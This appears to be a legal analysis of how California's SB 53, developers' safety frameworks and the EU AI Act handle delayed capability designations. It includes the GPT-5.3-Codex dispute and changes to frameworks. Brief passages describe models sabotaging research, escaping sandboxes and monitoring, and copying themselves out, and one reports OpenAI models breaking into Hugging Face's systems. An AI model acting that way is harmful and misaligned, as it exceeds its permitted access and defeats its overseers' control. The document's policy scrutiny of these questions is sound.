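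The best-known early case is Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, and released this model under ASL-3, which meant tighter security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and extra measures against its use for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic called the step precautionary and provisional. It had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold that required ASL-3, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. It did rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-4, and that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 needed ASL-3.

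Anthropic's statement about Opus 4 would have been easy to defend under the final version of SB 53, which was still a bill at the time. The statement would have been false if Anthropic had already concluded that the model crossed the threshold, or if the measures had not been in place. If further study had shown that the model was well below the threshold, the statement would still have been true, because Anthropic had claimed only to be uncertain.

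The episode also makes it harder for a developer to argue that it had to withhold safeguards until it finished its assessment, since a competitor applied them first and continued its assessment afterward. Under *Omnicare*, readers may take industry custom into account. If leading developers apply the safeguards whenever they cannot rule out a threshold, readers may therefore take "does not reach" to mean that the developer has ruled it out. A developer that has not decided would then mislead them by using those words. No court has considered this argument, and it would be weaker against a company that has stated in its published framework that it waits for a positive finding.

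### Claims to have followed the framework

In the Astra card, OpenAI wrote of internal work that did not yet meet its stricter security rules: "Workloads that were not compliant with these safeguards were paused". A log showing that one such workload kept running would contradict this. But one workload among thousands might not be material, and the claim could still be reasonable if staff had made a serious effort to find all the noncompliant ones.

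A missing designation can make a literally true statement misleading. Suppose a developer writes that it "applied every safeguard our framework requires for this model". If the framework requires the High safeguards only after a designation, the statement may be true just because the developer has not made one. A reader would probably take it to mean that the developer had assessed the model and given it the protection it needed. If the developer had a score above the threshold and was putting off the decision, the statement looks like a half-truth. The Attorney General would want the score, the date on which decision-makers saw it, and any explanation they gave for waiting. The developer could argue good faith if it waited because it had found a fault in the test, but not if it waited because of a launch date.

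A defendant might also argue that its statements described a document other than its SB 53 framework. OpenAI's system cards, for example, discuss its older Preparedness Framework. SB 53, however, defines a frontier AI framework broadly, as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and the Preparedness Framework seems to meet that definition. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview relates the company's tests to both its older Responsible Scaling Policy and its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote for SB 53.

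Even if a court disagreed, a false claim by OpenAI about the older framework could still violate SB 53's separate ban on false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. The choice of document therefore matters less here than in a dispute over whether a developer followed its framework, such as the one over GPT-5.3-Codex.

### General assurances of safety

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 states that the model "poses very low alignment risk", though higher than for previous Sonnet models. Alignment risk is the danger that a model acts against the intentions of its developers or users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports "no new concerning alignment properties". Both claims could fall under SB 53, which counts a model's escape from human control as a source of catastrophic risk if the harm would be large enough.

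It is hard to prove that a risk is not "very low" unless the company has defined the term, though an internal assessment that rated the risk as moderate would be good evidence. A claim of "no new concerning alignment properties" is a little easier to check, because one internal report of a worrying new behaviour would count against it. In *Omnicare*, the Court observed that people assume more investigation lies behind a specific claim than a vague one. A developer can therefore defend a vague assurance more easily, but probably not if it knew of a specific cause for alarm when it gave the assurance.

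A missing designation is more relevant to assurances about safeguards than to assurances about alignment, which have no bearing on whether a model can help someone build a weapon. OpenAI, for example, wrote that it had tailored the safeguards for the GPT-5.6 models "to sufficiently minimize the associated risks". A developer chooses its safeguards according to the capability level it has assigned, so if it has good reason to think that the level is too low, it has little basis for calling the safeguards sufficient.

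General assurances may become more important. According to the online notes *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, Anthropic's policy has moved from binary findings that a model is above or below a threshold toward overall assessments of risk. These assessments may well describe the danger more accurately, but they also give a court fewer statements that a single test result could prove false.

### California's rule on omissions

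California's courts would decide what "misleading" means in SB 53, and they have their own rule about omissions. Its best-known statement is Boland's opinion for a California appeal court in *Daugherty v. American Honda Motor Co., Inc.* (2006). Owners of 1990s Hondas claimed that an engine oil seal could slip and cause a leak, and that Honda had known this and not told them. They sued under the Consumers Legal Remedies Act, which prohibits a list of deceptive sales practices, and the state's unfair competition law.

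The court ruled against the owners, saying that an omission counts only if it is "contrary to a representation actually made by the defendant" or if the defendant was obliged to disclose the fact. Honda had promised to repair defects for three years or 36,000 miles. The owners found the problem long after that, and they could not point to anything Honda had said about the engine. The court contrasted an earlier case in which the maker of an off-road vehicle had advertised "positive braking" while allegedly knowing that the brakes did not work, so the advertisement itself would have concealed the defect.

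Honda had offered a free repair for some model years, and owners of older cars argued that this implied their own engines were sound. Boland agreed with the trial judge that people can't infer anything about other cars from a recall of some. By the same reasoning, a developer that designates one model High has not represented that its other models are below the threshold, which makes this view harder to defend.

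The rest of the rule gives this view more support. A claim that a model "does not reach" High contradicts an undisclosed finding that it does, much as the braking claim contradicted the facts about the brakes. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish summaries of their results, so a missing result looks like a fact that the developer had a duty to disclose. A similar argument failed in *Macquarie*, but under California's consumer law, breaching a duty to disclose is a separate basis for liability.

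Courts have since found such duties even where no statute stated them. In *Collins v. eMachines* (2011), another California appeal court held that buyers of computers with an undisclosed faulty chip had a valid claim under the same consumer act. A seller can have a duty to disclose an important fact that only it knows. Developers often have such exclusive knowledge, although a member of the public who reads a transparency report may not be buying anything.

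*Daugherty* also suggests that safety matters, because the court stressed that the owners had described only repair bills, with no injury or safety problem. Catastrophic risk is far more serious than repair bills. But the consumer statutes regulate sales and business practices, while SB 53's ban regulates statements. Even if a California judge borrowed the idea that a duty to disclose makes an omission deceptive, the judge would still have to find a statement in the report that the omission made misleading.

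California's unfair competition law, which the state used in its suit against OpenAI, offers another basis for a claim because it treats a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice. Only the Attorney General can recover penalties under SB 53, but the act preserves remedies under existing law, so it is unclear whether a private plaintiff could base an unfair competition claim on a breach of SB 53.

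### The invented example, date by date

The developer tells the public nothing before 10 April, so there is no public statement to challenge until then.

A developer that says nothing to the public may still make statements to others, and the ban also covers unpublished statements. If the developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its internal-use assessments in this period and writes that they have raised no concerns about cyber capability, it makes a false or misleading statement to the state. A similar problem arises if a spokesperson tells a reporter that none of the company's models has reached High. The statement is arguably true because the developer has not designated the model, but a listener would take it as a claim about what the models can do.

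The transparency report of 10 April gives the Attorney General the strongest claim. The developer wrote that its assessment of cyber capability "is continuing". A reader would assume that staff were still working on it and had no clear result. But the model had scored above the threshold 40 days earlier, and nobody had scheduled the re-test. That score is important because the framework makes it the criterion for High. If no one was working on the assessment, "is continuing" may be outright false.

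The developer would rely on the good-faith exception. Suppose its engineers had written in March that the test questions had leaked into the training data. Re-testing would then be sensible, and the company could honestly say that the work was unfinished. It would still have to explain why it was reasonable to leave out both the score and its doubts about the score. A developer can say publicly that a worrying question is still open, as OpenAI did in August when it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. If the engineers had instead written about how the High safeguards would delay the launch, the exception would be very hard to use.

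The report must also describe the other steps the developer took under its framework. The developer would find it difficult to describe them without suggesting that the model had the safeguards it needed, and any sentence that suggested this could also be challenged as misleading.

From 11 April to 30 June, the developer has no duty to update its report. It could break the ban by making a new claim in an interview or a blog post, but not merely by letting time pass.

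The 1 July announcement could break the ban only if its wording misled people, for example by claiming that the model had "now" reached High, which would suggest a recent discovery. The designation is also evidence about whether the April report was misleading. If the developer based the designation on a new test with a higher score, its decision to wait looks more reasonable. If it relied on the same 64% score, the Attorney General can ask what was continuing in April.

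### When the developer never runs the test

In variant B, the developer can still mislead people through careless wording. If it says the model "does not reach High", readers would expect some testing behind the claim, just as they would expect a company that calls its conduct lawful to have asked a lawyer. A developer that had done no testing could hardly call the statement reasonable.

Leaving cyber capability out of the report altogether is safer. SB 53 requires a developer to summarize the assessments it conducted under its framework, and here it conducted none on cyber capability. The Attorney General could reply that the developer promised in its framework to run a cyber test on every model, so readers will assume that it did. *Daugherty* gives this argument some support, because the court asked what the public expected. But Honda's customers had no particular expectations about the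 engine beyond the warranty, so the court did not have to decide how far an expectation can make an omission deceptive. The argument is much weaker if the developer promised a test only when staff consider it necessary.

The developer can also remove the problem by stating truthfully, "We did not run a cyber evaluation on this model." This gives readers the fact whose omission might have misled them. Few developers would want to publish it, because it would worry customers and might lead the Attorney General to ask whether the framework required the test. But a developer that did would have a good defence against a charge of misleading anyone, even though it had released the model with no score, no designation and none of the High safeguards.

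## The view that the duty to follow one's own framework does the work

A developer that openly admits to skipping a cyber test has probably misled nobody, but it may still have broken SB 53, which separately requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. On this view, the ban on false statements matters less than it seems, because a developer that withholds a designation its framework calls for has broken its own rule, whatever it told the public.

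The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made an argument of this kind in February 2026, when it accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. Nobody seems to have published the same argument about a missing designation, so that version rests on a reading of the statute.

### A duty that does not depend on speech

In AGORA's copy of the act, section 22757.12(a) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. Section 22757.15(a) sets a penalty for a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The Attorney General would have to prove what the framework required and that the developer did not do it, but neither section mentions knowledge or intent.

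The good-faith exception covers only statements, so a developer that fails to follow its framework because of an honest mistake still breaches the duty, although its honesty might reduce the penalty.

The duty also applies before release. A framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". A developer that describes such a review and then skips it has failed to comply, even if the public never hears of the model. The statement ban has little to apply to in that period.

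SB 53's whistleblower protection fits this duty well. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, who can go to the Attorney General if they have reasonable cause to believe the developer has violated the act. An employee who knows that the developer has not responded to a high score for weeks doesn't need to show that anyone lied about it. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports and share them at least quarterly with officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. OpenAI should also have written records, because it promises in its Preparedness Framework to document the reports its Safety Advisory Group receives, the group's decisions and its reasoning.

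### What the duty does with the invented example

In the invented example, the developer released its model on 10 April without the High safeguards, although the model's score of 64% was above the framework's threshold. On a plain reading, the release broke the framework regardless of how the transparency report was worded.

The developer would answer that its framework sets no date for a designation. It would say that the safeguards are for High models, and that this model became High only on 1 July, when the company decided it was.

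That answer depends on whether "High" describes the model or the company's decision about the model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework supports both readings. In one passage, systems that "reach High capability" must have safeguards before deployment, which sounds like a rule about what the model can do. In another, the Safety Advisory Group determines that a model has crossed a threshold and "therefore" recommends safeguards, so the safeguards follow from the determination. On the first reading, the duty applies even if the company never makes a designation, but on the second, the company can delay the duty by delaying its decision.

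The first reading would put a careful developer in breach whenever a model turned out to be more capable than its tests had shown, with no good-faith exception. The second would let a developer escape its framework by never meeting to decide a model's level. A court could avoid both results by reasoning that a framework that requires certain safeguards before release also requires the developer to decide the model's level before release, because the level determines which safeguards the model needs. The breach on 10 April would then be releasing the model without having decided its level. This seems the most sensible reading, but no court has considered it.

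The wide internal use from 20 March is not a breach, because the invented framework requires the High safeguards only before release. It could be a breach under a framework like OpenAI's, which has a safeguard for large-scale internal use of High cyber models.

In variant B, the developer never runs the test, and the compliance duty handles this case better than the statement ban. A developer that has promised to test every frontier model before release, as OpenAI has, breaks that promise by skipping the cyber test. Saying "We did not run a cyber evaluation on this model" is a good defence to a charge of misleading people, but under the compliance duty it comes close to admitting a violation.

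The result changes if the framework promises a cyber test only when staff consider one necessary. The Attorney General would then have to show that staff did not really make that judgment, or made it in a way the framework does not allow. Proving that a developer skipped a promised test is much easier than proving that it should have decided by a certain day.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The one public dispute over this duty was about which safeguards OpenAI had to apply after a designation it did make. On 5 February 2026, the company released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less guarded than the system card and posted that the model "hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026).

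A table in the Preparedness Framework lists the risks and safeguards for each threshold in separate columns. For High cyber capability, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and attaches no further condition. The worry is that the model might, for instance, sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's systems.

OpenAI found a condition in the neighbouring column, on risks. The column's description of models that could get around sandboxes and monitoring begins with the words "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a sequence of actions long enough to complete something like a cyberattack.

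In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that every High cyber model needed these safeguards for internal use. It said it meant that they were necessary only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. It promised to clarify this in future versions and added that it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy.

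*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the objections five days after the release. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI did not appear to have put the misalignment safeguards in place. It also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. If the rule was unclear, the group argued, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

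OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. A spokesperson said the model had not shown long-range autonomy on proxy evaluations, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation.

### A second finding with no test behind it

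Both readings of the rule raise the question of whether the model can carry out tasks autonomously. An appendix to the Preparedness Framework lists several claims a developer can use to show that it has dealt with misalignment risk, including that the model lacks this ability. If, as the critics say, the rule applied to every High cyber model, OpenAI could therefore have satisfied it by demonstrating a lack of autonomy. On OpenAI's reading, the requirement never arose unless the model was autonomous. The practical difference is that when nobody knows whether the model is autonomous, the uncertainty counts against OpenAI on the critics' reading and in its favor on its own.

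Nobody knew whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it did not have "robust evaluations and thresholding for long-range autonomy", meaning that it had no reliable test and had not defined what level would count. It relied instead on proxies such as TerminalBench, which tests how well a model completes tasks on a computer's command line.

The other evidence in the card was mixed. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in simulated network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tested the model, saw it continue to make progress on hard cyber tasks over tens of hours. But the model solved none of the challenges in a test by the security company Irregular of whether a model can plan and carry out multi-stage attacks. The framework's definition is also closer to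 completing an attack alone than to working for a long time.

OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out. On autonomy, however, it treated the absence of evidence as enough to proceed without the safeguards. It could defend the difference because the model had passed all three of OpenAI's cyber thresholds, while no threshold existed for autonomy. But a developer that has not defined a threshold can always say that no model has crossed it. The dispute was therefore partly about a missing designation. OpenAI had made the cybersecurity finding, but the safeguards also depended on a finding about autonomy, which it had no established way of making.

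If the rule did apply, OpenAI would have struggled to argue that its monitoring was enough. It had begun monitoring internal use of its models five months earlier, but the system reviewed activity only after it had happened. OpenAI wrote that this monitoring was not adequate for the kind of report the framework requires on safeguards for internal deployment.

### What has come of the complaint

There is no public sign that California has acted on it. The Midas Project returned to the subject in July, after OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...*, quoted its founder, Tyler Johnston, as saying that the model in that attack "clearly has long-range autonomy", and asking where the safeguards were now. (Others in the article argued that the models had reached Critical.)

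This is a fair point about the newer models. The attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released, so it does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability in February. It does suggest that OpenAI's narrower reading of the rule would not protect it for long, because models acquired the missing ability within months.

California sued OpenAI over the attack in November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* both describe claims of public nuisance and unfair competition. Neither mentions a claim that OpenAI failed to comply with its framework, though the state may still be able to raise one under unfair competition law. So far, the state seems to have brought the first large enforcement action against a frontier developer without relying on the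 duty to follow one's own framework, which looked best suited to the case.

### How a court might read a rule that the defendant wrote

The critics have the better argument on the text of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI listed the requirement without the condition, although it added the qualifier about large-scale deployment to the same line. Another table covers abilities that OpenAI studies but does not formally track, and its entry for long-range autonomy calls for a misalignment safeguards report if a model has High capability in any tracked category. OpenAI could reply that the report is listed under the heading "Potential response" and that the entry applies only to models that have long-range autonomy.

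Well before the dispute, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, summarised the rule much as the Midas Project later did. It described the rule as requiring misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, but ended the summary with "probably". A court could take this as evidence that the critics' reading is the natural one, or that the text was never quite clear.

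Under California's Civil Code, if a contract is still uncertain after courts have applied the other rules of interpretation, they interpret it against the party that caused the uncertainty. A framework is not a contract between the developer and the state, but the reason for the rule still applies because the developer chose the words and could have chosen clearer ones.

OpenAI would probably stress fairness, since courts are reluctant to penalise a company under a rule that did not give it fair warning of what it had to do. In such cases, however, the government has usually written the unclear rule. A developer has a weaker claim that it lacked fair warning about a framework it wrote itself, although the Attorney General could still misread the text.

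Much would depend on what OpenAI's staff wrote before the launch. If drafts from 2025 show that they meant the safeguards to depend on autonomy, "intended meaning" is accurate. If the autonomy condition first appears in the weeks when OpenAI was preparing to release a model that would otherwise have needed the safeguards, a court would have reason to see it as a change to the rule. OpenAI would then have had to publish a modified framework with a justification within 30 days, and a note inside a system card might not be enough.

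SB 53's instruction to construe the act liberally applies to the act and not to a company's framework, but it could still affect how a court interprets "comply with". The legislature's stated aim was more transparency, and a developer that resolves every doubt in its own favour after the event gives the public very little information about what it will do.

Interpreting a rule is also different from applying it. A judge can decide what "in conjunction with" modifies in a table, but is much less able to decide whether a model was autonomous, and would probably defer on that question to experts who had looked at the evidence honestly. OpenAI could therefore lose the argument about the text and still do fairly well in court if its proxy tests and its advisory group's opinion persuaded the judge that the model lacked autonomy.

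A strict approach to ambiguity would also have a drawback. If courts read every unclear promise against the developer, lawyers will advise developers to promise less.

### Rules that are hard to break

SB 53 leaves developers largely free to take that advice. It requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including defining capability thresholds and applying safeguards based on its assessment results, but it sets no minimum standard for any of them. Johnston, who was criticising OpenAI at the time, told Nolan that the law requires a company to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and then to be honest about it and stick to it.

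OpenAI's SB 53 framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, shows how much a change in drafting style can matter. Its middle cyber tier repeats the definition of High, but it has no counterpart to the disputed rule on misalignment safeguards for internal use. Instead, OpenAI writes that it tailors safeguards to a model's capability and deployment "as appropriate". The framework has tiers for loss of control, meaning the risk that people can no longer direct or shut down a model, but describes them as exploratory except where they concern AI self-improvement. OpenAI also says it "may from time to time" run lighter tests when it thinks a model's risks have changed, and it would be difficult to prove that the company had broken such a loosely worded commitment.

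Nolan's two articles show the difference. In February, the first described OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding under California law. In July, after OpenAI had published the new document, the second called the Preparedness Framework a voluntary commitment rather than a legal requirement. The Attorney General could dispute the later description, because OpenAI writes that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices", and the newer one refers readers to the older for details of how the company makes deployment decisions. But the state would first have to establish which document counts.

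A developer can also keep the decision for itself. OpenAI's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group's members, has the final say over its recommendations, and can make decisions without its participation, although the board can reverse leadership's decisions. If leadership saw a 64% score, thought the test was poor and declined to designate the model, it would have followed the framework, even if most outside experts disagreed.

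A developer's discretion is limited by the need for someone to exercise it. Leaders who weigh the evidence have followed the framework, even if their conclusion is doubtful. But if nobody considered the evidence, or the company put off the question until after a launch, it is harder to call the result a judgment. The Attorney General would do better to look for steps the developer skipped, such as a report that never reached the advisory group, than to argue that the developer's conclusion was wrong.

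SB 53 also does not require a framework to say how soon after a test the developer must decide. If the developer plans to sell the model, its release is a natural deadline, since most of the promised steps come before it. A model that stays inside the company has no such deadline unless the framework sets one.

### Changing the rule

A developer that does not want to follow its framework can change it, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 applies this rule to "material" modifications but does not define the term, and it does not require the developer to list what changed.

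*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much a reader can learn from developers' own explanations of such changes. Twelve developers had issued safety frameworks following an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Zhu gathered all the publicly available versions of these documents and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. A change counted as material if it affected, for example, who had to act, what triggered the duty, how strong the obligation was or what followed from a test result. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would know that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

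Developers published accounts of eight of the revisions, which contained 392 material changes. For 64% of these changes, the developer did not explain in its account how the specific commitment had changed. In many of these cases it mentioned only the general area, for example by saying that it had made its safeguard requirements less prescriptive. For 30% of all 392 changes, it did not mention even the general area. The other four revisions were all by xAI, which published no account of them.

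Excluding new commitments, 75% of the material changes across all twelve revisions weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Developers gave no clear explanation for 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

The 30% figure is more reliable than the 64%. Language models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. When the models disagreed with Zhu's final codes about what a developer had announced, they nearly always disagreed over whether a mention was full or partial, which affects the 64% but not the 30%. The study also cannot show that developers meant to hide anything, because the people who write a changelog may just describe the parts they worked on.

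Some of the unexplained changes are directly relevant to designations. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold for AI research capability as substantially accelerating progress, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rates of 2020–2024. The next version of its framework referred only to acceleration from "historical rates", while the company said in its announcement that it had sharpened its capability levels. A developer that ignored a measured doubling could have breached the first version, but it is much harder to say what would breach the second.

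Anthropic's revision of February 2026 was a more open retreat. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company removed its commitments to pause regardless of what its competitors did, and it explained at length why. But it did not publish a marked-up comparison with the old text, though it had for several other revisions. Its account also entirely omitted 27 of the 86 material changes that Zhu found, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

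Nothing in SB 53 would have stopped Anthropic from dropping the pause commitments. If the Responsible Scaling Policy counts as a framework under the act, Anthropic had to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. If only its separate Frontier Compliance Framework counts, the pause commitments may never have been enforceable under SB 53. The Frontier Compliance Framework has a changelog covering four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Zhu found that Anthropic had removed the three earlier texts from the website that hosts it. The Attorney General could demand those texts, but members of the public could not check which promises applied on the day of a particular release.

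Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. This would make it easier to notice when a developer has moved a threshold, but it would not prevent the move.

Because the act gives a developer 30 days to publish a changed framework, the published framework can differ from the one the company is following. Suppose the developer in the invented example raises its threshold from 60% to 70% on 20 March. It has until 19 April to publish the new text, nine days after the release. On the release date, 10 April, a model that scores 64% would be High under the published framework but not under the new one. The act does not settle which framework the developer must comply with in the meantime. The Attorney General could argue that it is the published one, since the act imposes the duties to publish and to comply in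 the same sentence. The developer would point out that the act gives it 30 days to publish the change.

The amendment would at least force the developer to give a public reason. That reason would be a statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk, so the ban on false statements would apply to it. If the developer wrote that it had raised the threshold because of new research, but its internal messages showed that the reason was the score of 64%, the Attorney General could sue over the false statement.

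## The view that only a duty to notify, with a deadline, closes the gap

SB 53 sets no date by which a developer must decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Some laws deal with this kind of delay by requiring a company to notify a regulator of a specified fact by a deadline. A company that stays silent past the deadline has broken the law, so the regulator does not have to find a statement that the silence made misleading or work out what the developer promised in its framework.

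Nobody seems to have published the argument that only a duty to notify by a deadline can deal with missing capability designations. The best evidence for it comes from the European Union, which has several notification duties with fixed deadlines, but none that sets a date for deciding that a model has reached a higher level of danger.

### What the AI Act takes out of the company's hands

The European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. In the Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, *Article 51* classifies a model as one "with systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. SB 53's threshold for a frontier model is ten times higher, so every frontier model under the California law is well above the European threshold.

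*Article 52* requires a provider (a company that develops a model and puts it on the market) to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition, or after "it becomes known that it will be met". The legislators included the second alternative because companies reserve computing power long before they use it, as they explained in the Act's preamble (*Recital 112*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). A provider will therefore often have to notify the Commission before it has a finished model to test.

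The provider may argue that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk, but the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, even if the provider never notified it of the model, or after an alert from a scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. A provider that disagrees with a designation must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and it must give new reasons.

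Designating a model under the Act is different from making a capability designation. When the Commission designates a model, it places the model in the systemic-risk class, which brings duties to assess and reduce the risks. It does not decide whether the model has reached a particular level in the provider's framework, such as High in cybersecurity. Two models can belong to the class even though only one can automate a cyberattack. The Commission learns from the notification that a powerful model exists or soon will, but nothing further happens under Article 52 when that model turns out to be more dangerous than the last one.

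Training compute is also a rough guide to danger, since better training methods can make a model more capable without more compute. The Commission can change the compute threshold and add benchmarks. A model below the threshold still belongs to the class if it has high-impact capabilities, but someone has to evaluate it first, usually the provider.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, which Osborne Clarke (2026) identifies as Regulation 2026/1744. The best-known change delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems. They now start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for systems built into regulated products (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The Commission's text marks no amendments to Articles 51 and 52, or to the articles on the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

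### The deadlines in the Code of Practice

The more detailed duties are in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Companies that sign it promise to write a framework with "systemic risk tiers", which work much like capability thresholds. The table also includes the Article 52 notification for comparison.

| Duty | Deadline | What starts the clock |
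|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model (AI Act) | Two weeks | An outside fact: the amount of training compute, used or planned |
| Approve a framework | Four weeks after that notification, and at least two weeks before release | Outside facts: the notification and the release |
| Give the AI Office the framework and its updates | Five business days | The provider's own approval |
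| Forecast when a model will exceed the highest tier reached so far | Part of the framework | The framework's timetable, but the date is the provider's estimate |
| Give the AI Office a model report | By release | An outside fact: the release |
| Update the report when its reasoning no longer holds | "A reasonable amount of time", then five business days after approval | The provider's judgement, which must be reasonable |
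| Update the report on its most capable models | Every six months, with exceptions | The calendar |
| Report a serious incident | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | An outside event, once the provider is aware of its model's part in it |

The AI Office receives the framework without redactions. Each update must come with a changelog that describes how and why the framework changed, which partly matches what Zhu proposed for American law. The five-day deadline starts when the provider has "confirmed" the text, meaning it has given the approvals its internal rules require. A provider can therefore delay sending an update by not approving it.

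The duty to forecast comes closest to capability designations. For each risk that has tiers, the provider must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. If a provider expects to reach the next cyber tier in spring and has announced nothing by summer, the AI Office has good reason to ask why. But a forecast does not bind the provider. The Code allows ranges and probability distributions, and a cautious provider could choose a range so wide that the provider would never look late.

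The model report contains far more than a Californian transparency report. A provider that follows the Code must use the report to justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and to state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The provider must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and all test results relevant to understanding the risks, so it cannot leave out a bad score by summarising.

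If the AI Office considers a provider to be acting in good faith, the provider may send the full report up to 15 business days late. Until then, it must supply an interim report with its justification for release and any news that changes the overall picture of risk. The Code does not list test results among the interim report's required contents, so the AI Office might have the provider's reasoning without the scores behind it for about three weeks after release.

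After release, the provider must update the report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined the report's justification. The Code's examples include a material change in the model's capabilities and evidence that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate. The AI Office could argue that such grounds existed before the provider acted on them, so the test gives the provider less leeway than it may seem to. The weakness is that the provider has "a reasonable amount of time" to make the update, with no fixed deadline.

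Incidents have the firmest deadlines. If a model's involvement led to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, the provider must report within two days of becoming aware of that involvement. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. These deadlines show that regulators can set short time limits for events inside an AI company, but they don't cover a high test score, which is not an incident because it causes no harm.

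### Who decides that a model has reached a tier

The provider writes the tiers and decides when a model has reached one. The Code requires the tiers to be measurable and based on capabilities. It also requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, so a provider whose model reaches the top tier has to define a higher one. But the Code doesn't set the number of days a provider has after a test result to decide whether the model has reached a tier.

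Under a framework like the one in the invented example, a model that nobody has designated keeps its ordinary safeguards, so delaying the decision makes release easier. Under the Code, however, a signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. It must also allow a safety margin for, among other things, tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability. A provider that has not decided should therefore hold the model back.

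This may do more to reduce delay than any of the numbered deadlines, because a provider has to reach a conclusion and explain it to the AI Office before release. The provider can still reach the wrong conclusion, or decide that a worrying test was a poor one, but the AI Office then has a document it can check against the scores. The requirement does not limit delay before release, or stop a provider from judging that a model falls short of a tier that others would say it has reached.

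The Code is also voluntary. The European Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as xAI, which signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta has not signed, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Meta must still notify the Commission under Article 52 and meet the Act's other duties, but it has to show by other means that it manages systemic risk adequately.

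Even for a signatory, missing one of the Code's deadlines is not automatically a breach of the law. The Commission can fine a provider for infringing the Act, and the Code is a way to show compliance with the Act. A signatory that ignores the Code weakens its evidence of compliance, but the Code also states that following it is not conclusive proof.

### Questions, tests and fines

Under Article 91 of the Act's consolidated text, the Commission can demand the documents that the Act requires, and any other information it needs to assess compliance, without waiting for a provider to volunteer them. The request must set a deadline and mention the possible fines.

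Those fines, under *Article 101*, can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. They apply to providers that intentionally or negligently break the Act or supply "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The word "incomplete" covers omissions, which New York gave up covering when its legislature dropped the word "omissions". But the Commission has to request the information first. If it asks a provider for every cyber evaluation of a model and the provider leaves one out, the Commission does not need to show that the rest of the answer created a false impression.

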